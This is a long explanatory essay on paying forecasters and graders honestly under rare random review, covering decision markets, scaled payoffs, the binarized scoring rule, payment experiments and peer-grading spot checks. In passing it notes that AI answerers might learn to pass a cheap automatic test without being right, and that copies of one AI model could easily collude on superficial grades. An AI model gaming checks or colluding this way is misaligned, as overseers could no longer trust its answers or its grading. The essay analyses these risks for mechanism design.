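For example, suppose the manager pays $100 times the quadratic score, and both markets start at 50% and end at 70% for A and 80% for B. Before scaling, the most she could owe traders is $16 if she hires A and $21 if she hires B. With a budget of $1,000, she must hire A with a probability of at least 1.6%, leaving at most 98.4% for B. At that minimum, if she hires A, she owes the full $1,000 if he finishes on time, and the traders together owe her $1,500 if he finishes late. Reducing A's chance to 0.1% would require a budget of $16,000.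 As the probability approaches zero, the payment grows without limit, although the average cost stays the same.

The manager must also sometimes hire the developer she expects to be worse. With these numbers, this lowers the chance of finishing on time by an average of only 0.16 percentage points, but the loss could be much larger if one of the actions were dangerous. She is also likely to break her promise, because once she has seen the forecasts she has an incentive to ignore the draw. Chen and colleagues consider such a promise "simply not credible" and think that decision markets may need a more believable mechanism to be usable in practice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) raises the same difficulty for construction projects and loans.

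Random review mostly avoids this second drawback, because the unwanted action is only a check of an answer that looks sound. If answerers report no chance of a fault in each of 10,000 answers, a minimum review rate of 1% requires about 100 such checks. These take the reviewer's time but don't force the organiser to accept a bad answer. The organiser might still be tempted to skip them to save money.

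### Who could lose the most?

In a scored decision market, both the traders and the organiser may owe large sums. Wang and Pfeiffer's gambled-asset shares limit a buyer's loss to the purchase price but increase the organiser's possible loss. She can't avoid this by choosing a smaller multiplier, because Wang and Pfeiffer proved that no other payout per share matches the scored market's expected payoffs for every trade.

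One of their examples shows how the liability moves. There are two actions, each with two possible outcomes. A trader raises the forecast of the first outcome from 50% to 88% for one action and lowers it from 50% to 27% for the other. The market uses the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The table assumes that the first action has a 1% chance of being chosen and that an unscaled share pays $1. In the third version, the trader makes the same forecast by selling the organiser shares in the outcomes he considers overpriced.

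| How the trader makes the forecast | Trader's largest loss | Organiser's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled scores | $143 | $57 |
| Buying shares | $2 | $198 |
| Selling shares to the organiser | $199 | $1 |

The two losses add up to $200 in every row, because the trader's position amounts to two shares worth up to $100 each. Changing the form of the bet shifts liability from one party to the other without reducing the total. An organiser who sells shares also can't know in advance how many traders will buy, so no fixed reserve is certain to cover the payouts.

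Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on part of this risk, much like the outside party that supplies the winnings in Hanson's audit lottery. The insurers would probably charge a fee, but the organiser could then give the worse actions smaller probabilities without risking such large losses herself.

### Paying for a recommendation instead

The manager could avoid the draw by giving one expert a share of the project's profit and asking whom to hire. The expert then wants the project to succeed, so the manager can follow the advice. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that scoring rules can reward honest recommendations in this way for any decision maker who wants to maximize an expected value. However, the manager learns less because she no longer gets an honest forecast for each action.

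Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, asked how much information an expert can be paid to reveal along with a recommendation. Paying by an ordinary score for forecast accuracy can reward bad recommendations. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad one is certain to fail. The failure is easier to predict, so an expert paid for accuracy would recommend the bad action.

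They instead let the expert buy shares in the project at rising prices. For example, a full share might pay $1 if the project finishes on time, with the price rising steadily from zero to $1 as the expert buys more of it. An expert who gives B an 80% chance of finishing on time should recommend B and buy until the price reaches 80 cents. He will then have paid 32 cents for 0.8 of a share, which is worth 64 cents on average, for an average profit of 32 cents. Recommending A, with a 70% chance, would earn him an average of only 24.5 cents. The manager can therefore learn whom to hire from the expert's recommendation, and how likely he thinks the project is to finish on time from the size of his purchase.

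Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from minor exceptions, any rule that rewards honest advice in this setting works like a sale or gift of such shares. Such a rule can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but not other details such as how uncertain that value is. The organiser can extend the scheme to several experts if she forbids bets against the project, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad action.

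This method is less useful for unreviewed answers, because a share can be paid only if people can observe the result whatever the organiser decides. A company will eventually see whether a project made money, but it may never find out whether an answer it accepted without review was correct. Paying the expert would then require the review that the organiser wanted to avoid.

### Other ways to avoid a random choice

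Another approach is to make forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more experts forecast the result of every possible action. Their scores are zero-sum, so one expert can gain only at another's expense. With two experts, each could, for example, receive his own score minus the other's. The decision maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any expert. The paper proves that she takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning any set of reports where no expert can gain by changing only his own. This requires no random draw.

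Two equally well-informed experts gain nothing by steering the manager towards a particular action, but an expert who knows more than his rival can gain by doing so. Suppose both know that B has an 80% chance of finishing on time, but only the first knows that A's chance is 70%, while the second thinks it is 50%. If both are honest, the manager hires B and neither expert gains. If the first instead claims 81% for A, she hires A, and he expects to beat his rival by 0.2² − 0.11², or about 0.028, under the quadratic score. The experts also expect to earn nothing from the zero-sum scores in equilibrium, so the organiser needs another way to pay for their research.

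*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests settling forecasts on a related quantity instead. For example, the manager might give both developers the same trial task before hiring either and ask traders to predict the results. She can then settle every forecast, but the trial must be a good guide to the real project. For AI answers, the related quantity could be the result of a cheap automatic test, though answerers might learn to pass the test without being right.

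Uncertainty about other people's reports can sometimes replace a deliberate random draw. In the small-loan scheme from *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, the lender always lends to the people who seem most likely to repay. The informants don't know who will be selected when they report, and this uncertainty is enough to give them a strict incentive to be honest.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats several of these methods as interchangeable ways to settle advice on evidence that the advice can't influence. It adds that an adviser can be paid for a recommendation whether or not anyone follows it, as long as an independent outcome shows how good the recommendation was.

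### Do people steer decisions in experiments?

Laboratory evidence suggests that traders exploit the fault less often than the theory implies. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, found manipulation only when a lone trader could move prices far enough and the decision followed the prices exactly or almost exactly. The manipulation disappeared once a second trader made it riskier.

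That is reassuring for busy markets, but less so when the chance of review depends on an answerer's own report. The answerer acts alone and freely chooses what number to report, and a fixed rule converts that number into a chance of review. These conditions are close to those in which Teschner and colleagues did observe manipulation.

Fear of manipulation can also lead to worse decisions when nobody is manipulating. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of market prices when some traders had a reason to distort them. Their suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody had distorted the prices. Removing the incentive to lie may therefore improve decisions only if the people who rely on the forecasts understand and believe that it is gone.

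## Experiments that pay a random few participants

Scaled payoffs preserve the average reward, but a person may not value a 1% chance of $100 as much as a certain dollar. Economists have gathered evidence on this because a participant in their experiments may make dozens of decisions, and paying for all of them is expensive. Many experimenters therefore pay each participant for one decision drawn at random, or pay only a few participants. In a count of 59 experimental papers as of 2011, 27 had a single task, 18 paid for every task, and 12 paid for one or several random ones. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), participants earned points towards a bonus that only five of them would win.

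### When random payment is sound

Random payment saves money, and it can also keep a participant's decisions from affecting each other. Ohio State University gives the example of several choices between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. If the experimenter pays for every choice, someone who hates risk might still pick the stock every time, because a portfolio of several stocks can be fairly safe. If only one choice counts, there is no portfolio, so the participant has reason to judge each choice on its own merits.

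Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) worked out in *Incentives in Experiments* when this reasoning holds. They assume that people prefer one set of choices to another if it gives them something better whichever decision the experimenter draws. Choosing your favourite option in every problem is then best, because you get a favourite under every draw. They prove that if an experimenter assumes nothing more than this, paying for one random decision is essentially the only method that guarantees honest choices. Paying for every decision requires assuming instead that a person's favourites in the separate problems also make the best bundle, which is not true in the stock example.

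The size of the probability doesn't matter in this argument. A participant whose decision has a 1% chance of counting should choose as if it were certain to count. The result therefore supports the refund rule, under which reviewed claims settle at their ordinary size. It doesn't cover scaled payoffs, because multiplying the payoffs changes the options. Someone who prefers an even chance of $3 to a certain $1 may well prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $300. The result also doesn't show that people will work as hard on a decision that probably won't count.

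Some people violate the assumption by combining their choices. For example, a participant might bet on red in one problem and on black in another, with both bets on an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. If a fair coin decides which bet counts, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the coin removes the uncertainty the experimenter wanted to study. According to *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the participants who disliked unknown odds combined their choices in this way, while the other half treated each choice separately.

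How the choices are presented also matters. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy tested random payment with the lists of choices that economists often use to measure attitudes to risk. They found that participants chose honestly when they saw the choices separately, but not when they saw the whole list together. A forecaster who submits a batch of claims at once is more like a participant who sees the whole list.

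### Rarer payment at the same stakes

Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Brianna Halladay reviewed the comparisons in 2016 and concluded that paying a random subset of participants, or paying for a random subset of decisions, generally works at least as well as paying everyone for every decision. Most of the evidence concerns simple choices, though, and many experiments use chances of payment well above 1%.

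Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis tested lower chances in 2024 by asking people how much they valued a product. People tend to exaggerate such values when no money is at stake. A 10% or 1% chance that the answer would count reduced the exaggeration, and the answers were statistically indistinguishable from those that were certain to count. This is encouraging for random review without scaling, at least when people already know their answer and only have to state it honestly.

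In a preregistered online experiment with 2,575 participants, different groups had a 100%, 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance of real payment, and another group knew that no decision would count. Each participant received a card worth $1 or $3 and named a price for selling it back. The computer then drew a random offer and bought the card for that amount if the offer was at least the named price, so the best answer was the card's exact value. In every group, answers missed the card's value by an average of about 50%, and only 15.5% of all answers were exactly right.

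Participants did equally well with no payment at all, so this doesn't show that a 0.2% chance of payment is as motivating as certain payment. They probably did equally well because mistakes cost almost nothing. If offers range up to $4, somebody who asks $1.50 for a $1 card loses about 3 cents on average when the decision counts. If only one of six decisions counts, the average loss is half a cent, and a 0.2% chance of payment reduces it to a thousandth of a cent. Since accuracy earns only half a cent even with full payment, we can't learn much from this experiment about the effect of rarer payment.

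Guido Baltussen and colleagues did find a difference in 2012, using a more complicated game based on the television show *Deal or No Deal*. Participants took more risks when the experimenters paid only one person in ten than when they paid everyone. Paying each person for one of ten games left average risk-taking unchanged, but earlier games influenced later ones. Both kinds of random payment also led to more errors. Judging a difficult claim that needs research is probably more like playing this game than like pricing a card with its value printed on it.

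### Rarer payment at higher stakes

None of these comparisons raised the stakes to make up for the lower chance of payment. An experiment published in 2006 did. Participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. One group was paid for all ten choices, a second for one random choice at the same stakes, and a third for one random choice at ten times the stakes. The third group therefore had the same average payment per choice as the first, as under inverse-probability scaling with p = 0.1.

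The first two groups made similar choices, but the third was more cautious. Participants apparently responded to the amount they would receive if a choice counted, without dividing it by ten. So scaling the payoffs did not reproduce the behaviour seen under full payment.

The online card experiment also included groups whose average pay was matched. Some participants received full payment for one of their six decisions, while others received a sixth of their total earnings from all six. Both payment methods produced equally inaccurate answers. But the amounts were only a few dollars and the multiplier was six, so this result can't rule out distortions when an organiser multiplies a $10 payment by 100.

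### How large payoffs distort a forecast

For a risk-averse forecaster, the size of the distortion can be calculated. Suppose she has $100 and logarithmic utility, and she believes a claim is 80% likely to be true. She reports r and receives a quadratic score worth up to M dollars if there is a review. After a review, her wealth will be

W₁ = 100 + M[1 − (1 − r)²] if the claim is true, and

W₀ = 100 + M(1 − r²) if it is false.

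With review probability p, her expected utility is

p(0.8 ln W₁ + 0.2 ln W₀) + (1 − p) ln 100.

Only the part in parentheses depends on her report. Setting its derivative to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = 4 × W₀/W₁.

If W₀ and W₁ were equal, she would report her true belief, 0.8. But a report above one half leaves her richer when the claim is true, so W₀/W₁ is less than 1 and her best report is lower than her belief. By lowering her report, she gives up some money if the claim is true, when she would be richer, to gain some if it is false.

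When the organiser reviews every claim and M = $10, her final wealth is about $110 or $104, and her best report is about 0.79. If the organiser reviews 1% of claims and raises M to $1,000, a review leaves her with about $1,013 or $604, and her best report falls to about 0.70.

| Review probability | Largest payment | Best report for a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | 0.79 |
| 10% | $100 | 0.75 |
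| 1% | $1,000 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.70 |
| 1%, without scaling | $10 | 0.79 |

The last row shows that the distortion comes entirely from the size of the payments. A bettor with the same utility would respond to larger payoffs by cutting her stake, but a forecaster whose payment formula is fixed can reduce her risk only by changing her report. With logarithmic utility, the distortion levels off once the payments are much larger than the forecaster's wealth, because increasing them further has little effect on the ratio W₀/W₁.

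A forecaster with $10,000 and the same belief would report 0.79 even when the largest payment is $1,000. An organiser who receives reports of 0.79 and 0.70 therefore can't tell whether the forecasters disagree about the claim or differ only in wealth.

The organiser could try to correct the reports. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people first forecast events with known probabilities. If somebody reports 0.70 for an event with a known 80% chance, the organiser can treat that person's later reports of 0.70 as 0.80. Every forecaster has to answer extra questions, and the correction fails if people treat the practice questions differently from the real ones.

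### Paying in chances at a fixed prize

Another remedy is to let a forecaster's score set the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the amount paid. Hossain and Okui (2010) do this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The idea of paying participants with lottery tickets goes back at least to a 1979 paper by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, and Franklin Allen described a version for forecasts in 1987.

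After the forecaster reports r, the organiser draws a random number K between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if her squared error, (x − r)², is smaller than K. Her chance of winning therefore equals her quadratic score, 1 − (x − r)². If she believes a claim is 80% likely to be true, reporting 0.8 gives her an 84% chance of winning overall, while reporting 0.7 gives her 83%.

The rule can be combined with random review by awarding a prize A only if there is a review and she wins the draw. If her wealth is w and her utility function is u, her expected utility is

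u(w) + p × E[S] × [u(w + A) − u(w)],

where E[S] is her expected quadratic score. Her report affects only E[S], and honesty maximizes it. The shape of u makes no difference, provided that she prefers having the prize to not having it. So the log-utility forecaster who would report 0.70 for a scaled dollar score would report 0.80 for a fixed $1,000 prize.

Hossain and Okui show that the rule also works for many people who violate expected-utility theory, because honesty raises the chance of winning the prize and most theories assume that people prefer a higher chance. Under prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses separately and weigh probabilities inaccurately, their proof requires that people see winning, but not losing, as a gain. They therefore advise against a consolation prize.

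The random number, K, can also reduce the number of reviews. A forecaster who reports 0.8 will have a squared error of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. She loses either way if K is below 0.04 and wins either way if K is above 0.64, so the verdict matters only in the remaining 60% of cases. An organiser who draws K after the report but before the review can skip the review in the other 40% without changing anyone's incentives.

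If a forecaster makes several claims and each can win its own prize, the forecaster's total earnings can take many values, and risk aversion can affect the reports again. *M Equilibrium* (2018) explains that when players aren't neutral to risk, one randomly selected report should decide whether they win a single prize. An organiser of reviews could likewise draw at most one claim per forecaster.

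The rule also fails if the forecaster cares about the claim for other reasons. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls the required condition state-independent preferences, meaning that the prize is worth the same to her whether the claim is true or false. Suppose she will lose her job if the claim is true. The money would be more useful to her in that case, so she should exaggerate the claim's probability. Hossain and Okui note that no scoring rule can correct for such an outside stake unless the organiser knows her utility function.

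### Why a rare prize still motivates less

The fixed prize makes honest reporting optimal, but it doesn't make a small chance of a large prize as attractive as its average value paid for certain. This matters when the forecaster is deciding whether to do research.

Suppose the same forecaster, with $100 and logarithmic utility, starts at 50% and can learn the truth before reporting. Research raises her chance of winning from 75% to 100% if her claim is reviewed. This raises her average winnings by $2.50, whether the organiser reviews every claim and offers a $10 prize or reviews 1% of claims and offers $1,000.

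Under full review, she would pay up to about $2.59 for the research, slightly more than its average value because it also removes the risk of losing. With the rare $1,000 prize, she would pay only about 60 cents. She pays for the research in every case but wins the prize in only one in a hundred, and with logarithmic utility, gaining $1,000 is only about 25 times as good for her as gaining $10.

The organiser would have to raise the prize to about $3.3 million to make her willing to pay $2.59 at a review probability of 1%. Most of this problem disappears if the forecaster is richer. Somebody with $10,000 would pay about $2.38 for the research when the prize is $1,000. The multiplier therefore needs to be small enough that the prize isn't far larger than the forecaster's wealth, even if the payment rule makes honesty optimal for a prize of any size.

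### Early tests of the fixed prize

Research before Hossain and Okui's had cast doubt on whether lottery tickets would help. In 1999, Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink found that participants paid in lottery tickets strayed further from risk-neutral behaviour than those paid in money.

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the numbers of red, blue and black balls in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a certain colour. One report earned a quadratic score of up to 600 yen, with a possible loss of 200 yen. Another earned a lottery between the same two amounts. The average squared error was 106 squared percentage points under the lottery and 170 under the quadratic score.

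The errors fitted the theory. When the true probability rose by 10 percentage points, reports rose by an average of 9.2 points under the lottery and 8.4 points under the quadratic score. Students who were more risk-averse in a separate task gave more cautious reports under the quadratic score, but not under the lottery. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated company earnings from ten forecasts. Risk aversion shouldn't distort these estimates under either rule, and Hossain and Okui found no significant difference between the rules.

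Each student had used both rules, so experience with one could have influenced how they responded under the other. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) ran a similar experiment in which each participant used only one rule, and the lottery still did better.

### Misreporting for a fixed prize

People may still misreport under a method that does better than the quadratic score. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report more honestly when they know exactly what the lottery offers. They told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one and asked them to report it. An accurate report maximized the chance of winning $8, and they told every student this explicitly.

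About 60 students took part in each version. In the main version, the screen showed the chances of winning for every possible report. In another version, students learned only that honesty was best and that the prize was $8. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the known probability. "Off-centre" probabilities are 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%.

| Information given to students | All false reports | False reports for off-centre probabilities |
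|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With exact information, false reports tended to move towards 50%. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this, since students' attitudes to risk didn't predict their errors. Students may instead have been responding to the table of chances. If the red urn has an 80% chance of being selected, changing the report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. A student who doesn't weight the two changes by their probabilities may think this is a good trade. One student wrote that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn was selected, and so mostly stayed near it.

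The calculator combined the two chances into one, which helped but left many false reports. Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting task and asked people to choose directly among the pairs of lotteries. A large majority still failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, so the difficulty of expressing a belief as a number isn't the only cause of the problem.

The errors were large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. Men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did when participants didn't see the exact incentives. Showing participants the incentives moved men's reports towards the centre, which shrank the gap to 4 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

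Other payment rules have similar problems. In a further test of the quadratic score, Danz and colleagues found that 39.2% of reports for off-centre probabilities were false when participants knew the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a method that compares a person's stated belief with a random number. Participants spent the same time on the task either way, and Sun attributes the errors to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reporting.

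An organiser could tell forecasters only that honesty is best, perhaps with a short description of how the draw works. Adding such a description, without figures, left the rate of false reports at 24.5%. But forecasters who take part repeatedly may learn the incentives anyway. In another version of the experiment, students started without the figures but saw their chance of winning after each round. The rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

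A larger prize may not help much if reviews are rarer. Reporting 70% instead of 80% cost a student an average of 8 cents, or 1% of an $8 prize. With a $1,000 prize and a 1% chance of review, the same false report would cost an average of 10 cents.

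## Peer grading with spot checks

In some large university courses, students grade one another's essays because the teaching staff can't read them all. Staff can grade a random sample and reward students whose grades match the staff's. They must then decide how to reward the grading they don't check. Rewarding students for agreeing with one another can lead them to collude.

As Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown (2021) point out in *Mechanical TA 2*, reviewing grades only on appeal discourages low grades but not undeserved high ones, because an author who deserved a low grade won't complain about a high one.

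### Agreement without information

Peer prediction means rewarding people according to how their reports compare with other people's. In the simplest version, two students grade the same essay and each earns a point if their grades match. A student who expects the other to read the essay carefully has a reason to do the same, since careful reading is the best way to predict the other's grade.

But a student who expects the other to write "good" on every essay should also write "good" every time. If everyone does this, nobody can gain by grading differently, and the grades contain no information about the essays. This is an uninformative equilibrium. It appeals to students because they always agree and never have to read the essays.

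According to *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), participants reported honestly in some peer prediction experiments but colluded on uninformative equilibria in another.

### When agreement payments require more checks

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), works out how many checks it takes to prevent collusion. In its model, a grader can either study an essay, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes none. Staff check each grade with a fixed probability p and reward agreement with their own verdict. For an unchecked grade, they give either a fixed reward or a peer-prediction reward.

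Suppose 70% of essays are good, careful graders are right 90% of the time, and the effort of grading carefully reduces a grader's payoff by 0.5 per essay. Staff check each grade with probability p and never make mistakes. A checked grade earns 10 if it is correct, and an unchecked grade earns a fixed amount, which we can ignore because everyone receives it. A careful grader then expects 9p − 0.5 per essay, and someone who always writes "good" expects 7p. Careful grading is better when p exceeds 25%, whatever the other students do.

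Now suppose an unchecked grade earns 1 if it matches another student's, and all the other students always write "good". Someone who joins them expects 7p + (1 − p). A careful grader writes "good" on only 66% of essays: 63% that are good and 3% that are bad but look good to him. He therefore expects 9p + 0.66(1 − p) − 0.5, which is better only if

2p > 0.5 + 0.34(1 − p),

or p > 36%. Staff must check more essays than before because a careful grader now loses the agreement payment whenever he writes "bad".

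The agreement payment helps if the other students are already careful. Two careful graders agree on 82% of essays, while someone who always writes "good" agrees with a careful grader on 66%. In that case, careful grading is worthwhile once p exceeds 18%.

| Payment for an unchecked grade | Other students | Checks needed to make careful grading worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Any behaviour | 25% |
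| 1 for agreement | Always write "good" | 36% |
| 1 for agreement | Grade carefully | 18% |

When p is between 18% and 36%, careful grading and universal "good" grades are both equilibria. A teacher who trusts the students to settle on careful grading could use fewer checks by paying for agreement. Gao and colleagues instead require the honest equilibrium to pay every student at least as much as any other equilibrium, so that students wouldn't prefer to collude. In the example, honest grading pays everyone more than universal "good" grades only if p exceeds 31%, which is above the 25% needed with fixed payments.

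Gao and colleagues proved that agreement payments never reduce the number of checks needed to meet this standard if some lazy equilibrium pays everyone at least as much as the honest one. This comparison assumes that careful grading takes no effort and staff check nothing. They showed that, under fairly natural assumptions, the condition holds for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without information about how graders' opinions are related. Agreement payments reward students for following the group, whatever the group does, whereas each student decides alone under a fixed payment.

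### Scaling the reward for checked grades

Inverse-probability scaling removes the uninformative equilibrium at any positive p. If a correct checked grade pays 10/p, a careful grader expects 9 − 0.5 from checks and a lazy one expects 7, however rare the checks are. Careful grading is then better by 1.5 if unchecked grades earn a fixed amount. If they instead earn 1 for agreement and everyone else always writes "good", the advantage is 1.5 − 0.34(1 − p), which is never less than 1.16.

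*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to Gao and colleagues' theorem, which holds the payments fixed. If staff can raise the reward for checked grades, they can make the share of grades they need to check as small as they like.

But raising all the payments together may not break the collusion. If a teacher made peer grading count for more of the final mark, this would multiply the rewards for agreement as well as those for checked grades. The effort of reading an essay would then matter less, but a careful grader would lose more by disagreeing with the group. Even if careful grading took no effort, it would be better than colluding only if 2p > 0.34(1 − p), so no multiplier could break the collusion when staff check fewer than about 15% of essays. Scaling only the reward for checked grades avoids this, provided the agreement payment stays small.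 In the example, the collusion could survive when checks are very rare if the agreement payment were above about 4.4.

The reward can also become impractically large. At p = 1%, one correct checked grade would earn 1,000 points, and a student who graded 20 essays would have an 82% chance of having none checked. Staff could award less than the fully scaled reward, because when unchecked grades earn a fixed amount, any reward above 2.5/p makes careful grading worthwhile. At p = 1%, that is still 250 points. If staff can award at most 50 points per grade, they must check at least 5% of grades.

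### Rewarding surprising agreement

Researchers have designed peer-prediction rules to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. One such rule pays the rate at which two students' grades agree on the same essay, minus the rate at which their grades match on different essays. If everyone always writes "good", both rates are 100%, so nobody earns anything. In the example, careful graders agree on the same essay 82% of the time and match on different essays 55% of the time. They earn 0.27 per essay, which is more than they would get by always writing "good", at least before accounting for the effort of grading carefully.

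This works if the students can only read an essay carefully or ignore it. But suppose they agree to call an essay "good" if it is longer than average, and half the essays are. Their grades on the same essay always match, and their grades on different essays match half the time, so they earn 0.50 per essay without reading any.

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable for any rule that doesn't use staff checks or prior knowledge of how graders' information is related. Such a rule bases rewards only on the pattern of reports, which could come from either the quality of the essays or their length. For any two patterns that the rule can elicit, the one with the higher reward might be the one that takes no effort. Even if the rewards are equal, students will prefer the pattern that saves them work.

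Gao and colleagues (2020) argue that even if students in a large class don't all think of the same cue, they could still arrive at similar grades by combining several superficial features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary. Copies of a single AI model could probably arrive at similar grades more easily.

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by making the opposite assumption, that lazy workers had no common cue. They simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers per item. The less effort a worker made, the more of his labels were random. Workers earned more for each rival they outscored. The two simplest agreement rules got workers to make 60% of the maximum effort for a smaller total payment than checking 60% of the items against the true answers. Three more complicated rules needed a slightly larger payment than checking 50% of the items.

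The advantage shrank when workers made little effort, because each worker was then scored against noisy labels. The simulation also assumed that workers honestly reported what they observed, so it didn't test resistance to collusion. It suggests that agreement can be a good measure of effort when nobody colludes.

Another remedy, a 2018 design by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, gives careful graders an extra reward for correctly predicting what less careful graders will report. A grader who reads an essay also sees its length, but one who looks only at the length can't easily predict a careful judgment. The design assumes that careful graders know everything the less careful ones know.

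Luca de Alfaro and colleagues also use staff checks, but they arrange students in layers. Staff check the top layer, and peer prediction motivates the layers below. If the top layer has a strong enough reason to be honest, the second layer should be honest too in order to match it, and so on down. It is then no longer an equilibrium for everyone to write "good". In the example, a careful student agrees with a careful grader in the layer above 16 percentage points more often than a student who always writes "good". A payment of just over 3 for each match would therefore cover the effort, with no multiplier. But every student must know which layer they are in and expect the students above to be honest. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, doubt that students will reliably reason this way in a classroom where some will almost certainly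 make no effort.

### Checking one grade more often than the other

Zarkoob and colleagues reduce the number of checks by varying the probability of a check with the reported grade, rather than by relying on peers. Students earn nothing for unchecked grades, so a check is a chance to earn a reward. Staff should check the less common grade more often. A lazy student is more likely to write "good", the more common grade, so "good" should offer fewer chances to earn the reward.

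In the essay example, their formula gives a check probability of 8.9% for "good" and 20.8% for "bad". A student who always writes "good" expects 10 × 0.7 × 0.089, or about 0.62, and one who always writes "bad" expects the same. A careful grader also expects 0.62 after subtracting the cost of effort, so slightly more frequent checks make careful grading the best choice. With one grader per essay, staff check 13% of essays, compared with 25% at a fixed rate. The probability varies here in order to change students' incentives, whereas in the decision markets discussed earlier, the organiser divides payoffs by the probability to prevent such a change.

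The saving shrinks when several students grade each essay, because a single "bad" grade triggers the higher rate. In one of Zarkoob and colleagues' examples, 80% of essays are good and both students and staff are right 90% of the time. With a fixed rate, staff would have to grade half the essays. The varying rate reduces this to 18% with three students per essay and 23% with ten.

Staff must sometimes ignore a verdict they already have when rewarding a student. Suppose one student calls an essay "good", another calls it "bad", and the "bad" grade leads to a check. If staff used the verdict to reward both students, "good" grades would earn rewards more often, and writing "good" without reading would become more attractive. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that always using the verdict for every student would increase staff's total work.

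The calculation covers only two grades, and staff must know roughly how common each one is. If 80% of the essays in the first example were good instead of 70%, guessing would earn more, and the necessary fixed rate would double from 25% to 50%.

### Spot checks in a real course

Teachers at the University of British Columbia have used spot checks in a grading system called Mechanical TA, named after the teaching assistants (TAs) who do the checking. Gao and colleagues report that it worked well over three years in a large class. Its successor, Mechanical TA 2, lets the teacher decide how many assignments to check and by default chooses them at random. A TA grades each chosen assignment and scores the students' reviews of it out of ten. Teachers can also reward agreement on unchecked assignments, but the developers turned this option off by default because of Gao and colleagues' theorem.

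Students begin in a supervised group, where a TA grades every assignment and only the TA's grade counts. They can move to an independent group by doing well on real reviews or on "calibration" essays, which staff have already graded. The system starts with ten points for a calibration review and subtracts the squared error on each question, so two errors of one point leave eight points and one error of two points leaves six. By default, a student needs 35 points out of 50 over the last five reviews to become independent.

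Zarkoob and colleagues describe a course on computers and society with 117 students, 1,203 submissions, 460 TA reviews and 75 appeals. About 40% of students were independent by the first assignment and about 80% by the second, and the share stayed near that level afterward. Some students returned to the supervised group after spot checks, appeals or complaints about their reviews.

Zarkoob and colleagues see this as evidence that the system motivated most students to review well. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group, so we don't know how the same students would have graded without random checks. We also can't tell from this course what happens when reviews are very rare. There were 38% as many TA reviews as submissions, although many were compulsory reviews of supervised students' work.

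The published description of the course mentions no multiplier, so the course did not test scaled payoffs either. Demotion may have a similar effect, however, because a rare check can affect much more than the score for a single review. A student can lose their independence after one bad review, and teachers can require supervised students to do extra calibration reviews every week.

### Markets that settle themselves

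A prediction market could avoid staff checks by using a later trader's forecast in place of a verdict. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes such a market for questions that are impossible or too expensive to settle. Traders arrive one at a time, and each reports a probability after seeing all the earlier forecasts and adding some private information. After each report, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else earns.

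If a trader changes the forecast from a to b and the final forecast is f, he earns

f ln(b/a) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)].

Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns about 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses about 0.09 if it closes at 50%. The payoff is the usual logarithmic score, with the final forecast in place of the true answer.

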